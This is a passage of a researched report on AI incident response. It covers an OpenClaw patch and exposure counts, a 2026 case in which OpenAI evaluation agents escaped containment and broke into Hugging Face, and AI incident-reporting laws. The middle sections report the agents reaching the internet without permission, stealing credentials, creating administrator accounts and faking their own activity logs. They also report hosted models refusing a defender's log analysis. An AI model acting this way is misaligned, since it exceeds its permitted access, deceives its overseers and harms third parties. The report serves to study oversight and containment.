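| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a fix at the maintainers' request |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The fix enters OpenClaw's main code |
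| 29–30 January | OpenClaw releases the fixed version, 2026.1.29 |
| 1 February | A second finder, depthfirst, publishes details, and the US vulnerability database lists the flaw |
| 2 February | GitHub adds the flaw to its advisory database |

Techzine dates the release to 29 January, and The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) to 30 January. Either way, OpenClaw fixed the flaw in just over two days, whereas Apache took 16 days to produce its first attempted fix for Log4Shell. Ethiack probably helped by writing a fix itself and submitting it the day after reporting the flaw.

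Users had far less time than the maintainers. Ethiack's post, dated 29 January, links to working attack code, so attackers could have had the code before many users heard of the update. But depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) shows that another team had found the flaw independently, so waiting to publish might not have kept it secret for long.

### How many installations stayed vulnerable

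*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (Hunt.io, 2026) counted more than 17,500 vulnerable installations reachable from the internet on 3 February. Three days earlier, *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Censys, 2026) had counted more than 21,000 visible installations of any version. Together, the counts suggest that roughly four in five still needed the fix, but the firms used different methods and the total was growing daily.

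Later in February, the firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 visible installations and considered 63 per cent of them, or about 25,000, vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports that the same firm counted 15,200 installations that attackers could take over, although it had by then found more installations in total. The smaller number may reflect a stricter test. Techzine reported that most installations were running versions older than the fix, which supports the 63 per cent figure. Mastodon's administrators did better in 2024, when about a third of servers lacked an urgent fix after five days.

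There appears to be no comparable figure for later months. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 visible installations on 31 March, less than half of SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000, but did not report their versions. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reported that the firm Cyera disclosed four other flaws in the spring and put the number of public installations at about 245,000. The true number is unlikely to have halved and then quadrupled in a few months, so much of the variation probably comes from different counting methods.

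Scanners count installations by trying OpenClaw's usual network port at a huge number of internet addresses and checking each reply for features typical of OpenClaw, such as its page headers or security certificates. Some count only machines whose reply includes the software's name, which CyberDesserts notes can make the result up to 1,000 times smaller. Results also depend on the scanning period. Censys counted on one day, while Bitsight's total, which Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports as more than 30,000, covered 13 days and could include machines that had already gone offline. One address can also host several installations.

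Scans also miss anyone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer behind a router or reaches it through a private tunnel. According to depthfirst, most users run it locally. The flaw affected them too, so the published shares cover only a minority of the people at risk. Local users may have updated sooner than people who left a control page exposed to the internet, or later, because no scan would prompt anyone to warn them.

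The count of exposed installations can also fall without people installing the fix. If someone closes the port, their installation disappears from the next scan, but it may still be running the old version, which a malicious link can reach through the browser.

### What the project could not do

OpenClaw's developers could remove listings, block downloads, release fixes and publish warnings, but they could not uninstall an add-on from someone's computer. Koi offered a free checker that compares a user's installed add-ons with its list of malicious ones, and in June VirusTotal (2026) described a tool that monitors an agent's folders and can quarantine dangerous files. Both work only for people who install them, and those people are probably already worried about security.

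Deleting the add-on would also leave behind the separate program it had led the user to install. Nor would it undo the theft of a password, which only the victim can change. The flaw left a similar problem, and depthfirst advised users to update and, if they suspected a leak, to replace their tokens too.

The developers could not force updates. They were releasing several versions a week, usually with security fixes, so someone who checked once a month could easily fall ten versions behind. Heise's *Constant patching* advised users to check for new versions regularly and install them immediately.

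Identifying victims was even harder. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned university users about the flaw in early February and reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. This offers little reassurance, because evidence of an attack would be on thousands of private machines that no investigator could search.

Larger hubs have the same difficulty. In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, which removed them within a day. Hugging Face could count the downloads but not the people who had run the models. Download counts can also overstate the harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of malicious add-ons had 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had copied existing add-ons and inserted the harmful code later, so some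 of those downloads may have been harmless.

### Help from model providers and hosts

Many OpenClaw users connect their agent to a hosted model, which gives the model's provider some control. The provider could disable API keys that the malware stole, or search incoming requests for the text of known malicious add-ons. It could also refuse requests from outdated versions of OpenClaw, if those requests included the version number. This would be the closest thing to a forced update, but users could avoid it by switching to another provider or running a model on their own machine.

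The help that OpenClaw describes instead improved the code or the hub. OpenAI, where Steinberger now leads a team, provided free use of its models and a tool for finding flaws. NVIDIA contributed engineers, Microsoft and GitHub supported the project through a security fund, and Tencent supplied full-time maintainers. OpenClaw does not mention any company warning its own customers about infected or outdated agents.

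Hosting companies were well placed to do that. By CyberDesserts' count, about half of the installations visible on 31 March were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which know who rents each machine. They could have emailed those customers, as volunteers wrote to the owners of neglected fediverse servers in October 2024. On 11 March, the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw on office devices at state companies and agencies, but those devices were largely separate from the rented cloud servers.

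### OpenClaw's security process in late 2026

A non-profit foundation with a full-time team now runs OpenClaw. Steinberger used to handle releases alone, but two people now handle each one, and automated tests check every proposed change. OpenClaw has also added a long-lived version, which should make it easier for people who need stability to stay up to date without installing new features every few days.

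The project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 as advisories and rejected 746 as invalid. Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly. Published advisories also slowed after a burst of 150 in 12 days in late February, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). But *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) records a total of 602 by 15 May, so the project was still publishing four or five a day.

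Some of the rejections depend on OpenClaw's assumption that each agent serves one trusted person. The project therefore doesn't treat it as a flaw if people who share an agent can misuse each other's access. That rule is reasonable for a personal assistant but less reassuring now that companies use the software.

The security firm Trail of Bits has since examined OpenClaw's code under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that helps open-source maintainers confirm and fix flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the firm confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, and that OpenClaw fixed them in both its regular and long-lived versions. That is a much better result than its developers could have expected in January. But five days after that report, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, in OpenClaw's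 connection to the workplace chat service Slack.

Some protections still depend on the user. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, includes a sandbox that isolates untrusted code, but the sandbox is off by default and the software stores passwords and keys unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register. The release also made OpenClaw easier to install, so it is likely to attract more people who would not think to turn the sandbox on.

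## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of the model hub Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to realise that the models were its own. This happened even though OpenAI could watch and switch off the agents in its own laboratory, unlike OpenClaw's developers, who can do neither with the copies of their agent that other people run.

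Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got loose. Responders to the worm had trouble reaching one another. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact by 17 July 2026, but took three more days to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

The timeline below draws on OpenAI's August technical report and on Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes at length. Times are in UTC.

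| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | | Staff open a security incident after an internal service fails |
| 7 July | | Evaluations resume |
| 9 July | Earliest attacker activity that staff later recover | |
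| 11 July (Saturday) | Agents extract data from a server, then run commands on it | |
| 13 July (Monday) | Staff have cut off the agents by 14:14 | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July (Sunday) | | A new alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
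| 20 July | Staff compare evidence with OpenAI | Staff link their agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face's record begins on 9 July because its staff recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents used before they reached Hugging Face.

### The weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday. About 58 hours later, they ran their last recorded commands, at 13:37 on Monday according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no time for the first alert or for the first action by staff, so it is unclear how much of the 58 hours was detection and how much was containment.

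The disclosure suggests that the weekend was part of the problem. It describes the intruder moving through several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) "over a weekend". It also lists an improvement to alerting, so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts had probably not been working well.

Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts never received a high enough priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem with Hugging Face's input, explains in an article for the training company SANS that each early probe looked too minor to escalate. Thousands of failed attempts also hid the few that worked. Hugging Face says an AI system that sorts and correlates its security alerts exposed the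 intrusion. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts late.

The delay was harmful because the agents worked so fast. They went from running their first command on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, most of them on Saturday night. Two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily counts. If staff had cut off the agents within 24 hours of that first command, they would have been too late to protect many passwords and keys, but they would have prevented the copying of four private code repositories, which began early on Monday.

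The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, includes a recommendation for dealing with weak signals. Companies can plant fake passwords and servers that no employee has a reason to use, so a single attempt to use one justifies waking somebody up.

After the intrusion was detected, Hugging Face staff closed the routes the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and told users to change their access tokens as a precaution. They also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, which was safer than trying to prove that doubtful machines were clean. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* explains that the agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the servers, and staff could not always tell it from real malware.

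The company found no sign that the agents had changed a popular model or software package. That would have been the worst outcome for a hub, because users would have downloaded the altered version before anyone noticed. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to the tests they were taking.

### Why OpenAI found out later

OpenAI had much better records of the agents than Hugging Face did. It could examine both their commands and their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Even so, the alert that led its staff to stop the evaluation came 54 days after the first internet access, which they had noticed at around the time it happened.

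The evaluation's purpose probably made the early signs easier to dismiss. It measured how well models could find and exploit flaws in software, so agents probing a network looked much like agents doing what OpenAI had asked. When the alert of 27 June led responders to the evaluation, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face had no innocent explanation for the same behaviour on its servers.

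According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or did not grasp its significance, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May.

The response on 5 and 6 July was quick and competent by the standards of an ordinary break-in. Staff took the affected service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a software flaw to the vendor. But they closed one way out without finding out why the agents kept looking for one. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July an agent had reached the internet again.

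Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning in real time, either. OpenAI had automated monitors for chains of thought but did not run them on these evaluations. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that their actions were unauthorized. However, OpenAI reached this conclusion after improving the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

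OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI learned it had caused the intrusion. Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used.

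Each company therefore had information that could have helped the other identify the incident. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July included no server or account names that readers could search for in their own logs. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's name, asking OpenAI about it privately on 17 July might have saved three days. Publishing the name would have been riskier, because attackers often work through other people's machines and Hugging Face could have accused an innocent company. The Conficker group had shared such information privately among its members.

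Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May, the decision to continue in June and the response on 19 July. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, it is hard to tell whether the on-call staff in June made a poor judgement or followed a poor rule. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

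### Logs that hosted models would not read

After Hugging Face shut the agents out, it needed to find out what they had taken. The evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them encrypted, repetitive or pointless. At one minute per event, a single analyst would have needed nearly 300 hours to read it. Meanwhile, any stolen password the team had not yet identified might still work.

The team first gave the log to hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work."

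It is unknown whether the classifier that Anthropic had just added to Fable 5 caused any of the refusals. Some refusals would be hard to avoid in any case, since an attacker could paste in the same commands and claim to be investigating them, and a provider cannot tell from the text alone whether that claim is true.

Hugging Face switched to Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff decode the encrypted material, build a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from false trails. The decoding mattered most for containment, because without it the team could have left many stolen credentials in use. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after decryption.

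Hugging Face said AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials within the company.

Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure how many requests the hosted models refused, how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made or how much checking people had to do. It also has an interest in showing that open models are useful, because it distributes them. Its reconstruction agrees with OpenAI's on the main events, which is some evidence of accuracy, but the two are not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report.

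Hugging Face wrote that its experience with the refusals was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaints on to the providers. It advised other companies to choose and test, before an incident happens, a capable model that they can run themselves.

### Vetted access or a model of one's own

A provider could instead vet defenders in advance and relax some safeguards for those it approves. Anthropic has already done something similar with Mythos 5. The provider can monitor how an approved team uses the model and cut off anyone who lied to get access. The team gets a powerful model without buying the hardware to run one.

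Several people in the debate want defenders to have more access to AI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Gadi Evron of the Cloud Security Alliance wants priority access to both commercial and open-weight models, as Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* reports. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

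Lee is sceptical about relying on a provider's permission, and wrote in his SANS article, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not have time to apply for an exemption, and even approved access can be withdrawn, as it was for users of Mythos 5 in June. Vetted access also requires the victim to send live credentials and details of its network to another company when it may not know who attacked it.

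A hospital or a small software firm might struggle to host GLM-5.2 itself, even in the compressed version Hugging Face used, which needs less memory. Hugging Face already had suitable computers and people who knew how to run large models. In comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for companies without expensive servers, and another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four compact machines, but neither offered test results.

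For organizations that can afford one, a tested model on their own machines seems the better emergency fallback, because nobody else can withdraw it during an incident. Vetted access would help many more organizations, but only if they could enrol before they needed it. Neither arrangement requires providers to relax safeguards for the general public. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, which is part of the wider argument over open weights.

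### What OpenAI could shut down

Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 13 July, but this protected only Hugging Face, much as a fediverse block protects only the server that applies it. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. From then until 19 July, the agents worked on OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster there.

Once the company understood what was happening, it had many ways to respond. On 20 July its staff blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut the test environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and they had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model most responsible and others derived from it. It then moved the weights into restricted storage,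 removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

No developer could do this with an open-weight model. Even within OpenAI, finding every copy took time. The company later discovered another version of the model, which few people were using, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its newest models intended for release. On 26 August it said that its largest planned run was still on hold and that the cost and delays were significant. The company bore much of the burden of containment itself, whereas most of the harm from the original failure had fallen on Hugging Face.

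OpenAI could not repair the damage outside its own network, but its records helped identify other people who needed a warning. Forlini reports that the models had broken into four accounts on four public services, and that OpenAI promised to notify the owners.

### Thirty minutes to decide, 35 seconds to stop

OpenAI has since changed who decides whether to stop an evaluation and how quickly they must decide. Its monitors now send the most severe alerts to safety, security and research staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

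The rule would have made a clear difference on 19 July. The alert arrived at 12:03, so staff would have had to pause the evaluation by about 12:33 if they had received it immediately. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI stored its passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

It is less certain that the rule would have helped on 27 June. The alert that day was real, and responders correctly traced it to the evaluation, but they wrongly concluded that the activity could safely continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the activity only if the monitoring system or another member of staff had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is therefore writing definitions of severity that cover attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized contact between agents. These definitions may matter more than the 30-minute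 limit, because they determine which alerts the limit applies to.

These agents could also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July they averaged more than five recorded actions a minute, or about 160 in 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the 11 July rate, the agents would complete about three more actions in that time.

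The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, and in the summer OpenAI took weeks to give it. It has acted sooner since. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The recurrence suggests that the barriers added in the summer were still incomplete. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

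## Incident reporting laws and whom they reach

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, but an official there told legislators in August 2026 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. Most AI reporting duties fall on a named developer or provider and cover severe harm. They therefore miss much of the misuse of hosted models and nearly all misuse of open-weight models that people run privately.

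### The main duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, major infrastructure disruption or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authority | European Commission |
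| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | National authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for details | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users; other national teams |
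| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | Governor and legislature; the public only through yearly totals |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Department of Financial Services | Other public bodies |
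| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators that suffer an attack | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Other federal agencies |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report once it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authority before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. Once informed, the authority has seven days to act. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a business using the system must report instead if the provider doesn't answer it within 24 hours.

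Article 73 has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Separate rules already apply to the largest general-purpose models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice, a voluntary way to comply, sets the deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as police reports and social media, which is about the only way the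 developer of an open-weight model could find out about an incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Before then, companies mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*. The Act also requires manufacturers to warn affected users, which no other rule in the table requires of the reporting company. A national response team normally passes each report to its counterparts in other countries, but European Commission guidance allows it to delay in exceptional cases, such as when sharing the details could help attackers.

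The Act is less strict with open-source projects. An organization that supports open-source software for commercial use without selling it, such as the Apache Software Foundation, counts as a "steward". Stewards have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they take part in development, and authorities can't fine them. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use its reporting site "once applicable". Most of the Act applies from December 2027. An unpaid programmer who publishes code without commercial activity has no duties under the Act.

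Unlike the AI laws, CIRCIA requires the victim of an attack to report it. Its deadlines do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect, and in 2025 CISA moved its target for issuing that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
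- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A gang that directs a model through an attack could therefore cause damage on that scale without triggering the duty to report.

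In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that New York and Illinois define the term identically. They tested the definition against the Hugging Face intrusion. Because nobody died or was injured, only the provision on deception could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the evaluation was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But an intrusion with limited financial damage fell far short of showing a greater risk of mass casualties.

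Arnold and Llerena wrote in July and the Cal OES official spoke on 10 August, before METR reported later that month that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes the deception much easier to establish, but the link to catastrophic risk is still doubtful, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report.

The definition also requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it knows whether to report. Yet officials want reports so that they can investigate such questions. Even when the duty applies, SB 53 requires very little information. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

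Lawmakers are trying to widen the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, the Governor of California sought advice in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on adding loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer to the definition. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider reporting and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. A July version of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act had three reporting triggers that did not require harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

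None of these proposals is law. They would probably cover another incident like OpenAI's, but they would do little about private copies of open-weight models. Even California's *SB 1047*, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reports on modified versions of a model only if the original developer controlled them.

### One attack with two kinds of model

Suppose an extortion gang attacks a company that runs hospitals in San Diego and Antwerp. The gang's AI agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the hospitals' remote-access software, and the gang uses the flaw to break in and encrypt patient records. Both emergency departments turn ambulances away for two days, but nobody dies.

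In one version, the gang uses a hosted model from a large American developer that has signed the EU code. The developer's logs contain most of the attack, but SB 53 doesn't require it to tell California, because nobody stole the weights and the model did what its users asked. That would be true even if a patient died. The RAISE Act wouldn't require a report in January either. In the EU, the developer would probably have to report the attack to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

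The hospital company must also report, to the Belgian authorities under the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity rules and, once CISA's rule is in force, to CISA. The maker of the remote-access software must send its first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

If the gang instead downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing, and runs it on its own computers, the hospitals and the software maker have the same duties as before. The model's original developer may have signed the EU code, but it has no logs of the attack and may never learn that its model was involved. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, and the gang would be unlikely to report itself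 even if it had to.

| Party | What it could report | Hosted model | Private open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Accounts and prompts, if it hosts the model | Must tell the EU AI Office, but not California | No duty unless it learns of its model's role |
| Hospitals | Damage and traces of the break-in | Must report | Must report |
| Maker of the remote-access software | The flaw and its fix | Must report and warn users | Must report and warn users |
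| Model hub | Who downloaded the model | Not involved | No duty under these rules |
| Police | Contents of any computers they seize | No duty under these rules | No duty under these rules |

The duties on the hospitals and the software maker work equally well in both versions because they don't depend on who controls the model. They also help most with containment, since other hospitals can install the fix. But hospitals can rarely tell whether an AI agent found the flaw, let alone which model it used. If the gang attacked ten hospitals, officials might receive ten good reports without learning that a particular modified model was on the hub for anyone to download.

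How much this matters depends on what officials could do with the information. They could ask a hosted provider to ban the gang and search for its other accounts. If the gang ran a private copy of an open-weight model, officials could ask the hub to delete the listing and could tell the developer which safeguards had failed, but neither step would stop the gang. Reports about open-weight misuse are therefore more useful for deciding how to release the next model than for containing the current attack.

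Less dramatic misuse may not require a report. SB 53 did not cover Grok's sexualized images of real people, and it would not cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages that pretend to be from a bank. Victims have most of the evidence in such cases, and they can submit it through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but they would have to explain why the event was a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's.

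### Extending duties to hubs and large hosts

Model hubs and companies that rent out computers sit between the developer and the person misusing a model. Their download and payment records could help link the model to that person, which victims and developers lack the information to do.

Such companies already have to report some crimes. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the police when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. In the hospital case, the Act might apply to a hub that received convincing evidence about the attack, but it wouldn't require the hub to tell the model's developer or an AI regulator.

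A broader duty could apply when a large hub or host learns that a particular model or machine on its service has contributed to serious harm. The company would preserve its records and notify one authority and the developer. If the model endangers the people who run it, for example because it contains malware, the company would also warn those who downloaded it. A warning would not help when people misuse a model deliberately, and it might even advertise the model.

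Cost is a reasonable objection, because a hub as large as Hugging Face could receive a very large number of complaints. More reports are also not always useful. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the National Center had received over a million AI-related reports in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found the material in AI training data but did not say where it came from, so investigators could do little with those reports.

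Privacy is hard to protect under a reporting law. If a model hub had to identify everyone who downloads a model, it would build a register of researchers and hobbyists, nearly all of them innocent, which attackers might steal. If a hosting company had to look for misuse, it would need to inspect its customers' machines, although many people choose open-weight models to keep their data private. Requiring companies to report only harm they know about would avoid most of this surveillance, but it would also reward them for not looking, so the law would need to count a credible complaint as knowledge.

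The rules should also exempt volunteers. The administrator of a small fediverse server, who already struggles to cover its costs, can't keep a lawyer on call to meet a 72-hour deadline. Legislators could set a size threshold and borrow the Cyber Resilience Act's exemption from fines for non-profit projects. With those limits, a reporting duty on large commercial hubs and hosts seems worthwhile, because they would only have to pass on facts they already have. But neither would have a record of a gang that got its model from a friend and runs it at home.

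Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would distract staff from stopping the harm, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. This seems better than SB 53's single 15-day deadline. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day, so a report that arrives two weeks after discovery is useful mainly for learning from the incident.

### Reports filed so far

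Cal OES has not yet published figures on the reports it has received. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no summary as filed. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The summary may not settle the question because it will contain only anonymous totals, and a total of zero could mean that developers are ignoring the law or that no incident has met the law's narrow definition. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature and governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information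 about serious incidents.

Companies also share some information among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they were using the agreement.

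A voluntary White House accord may improve how companies respond internally to incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says the federal approach favours self-regulation over government oversight.

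Outside auditors could be useful if companies let them examine failures. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the July intrusion. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could give auditors access to evidence about both. Nvidia and several other signatories publish open-weight models. Their auditors could check how carefully the companies test those models before release, but not what people do with the copies.

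## Comparative studies and the dispute over open weights

The incidents at xAI and Hugging Face can't show whether misuse is easier to stop when one company hosts the model, because the harms were different and the people in charge differed in how much they wanted to stop the misuse. A fair comparison would need many similar incidents involving hosted and open-weight models, with the dates when each was detected and contained. Nobody appears to have published one. The nearest substitutes are a large survey of responses to AI incidents and a mathematical model of who gains when a developer releases weights.

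### What news reports show about responses

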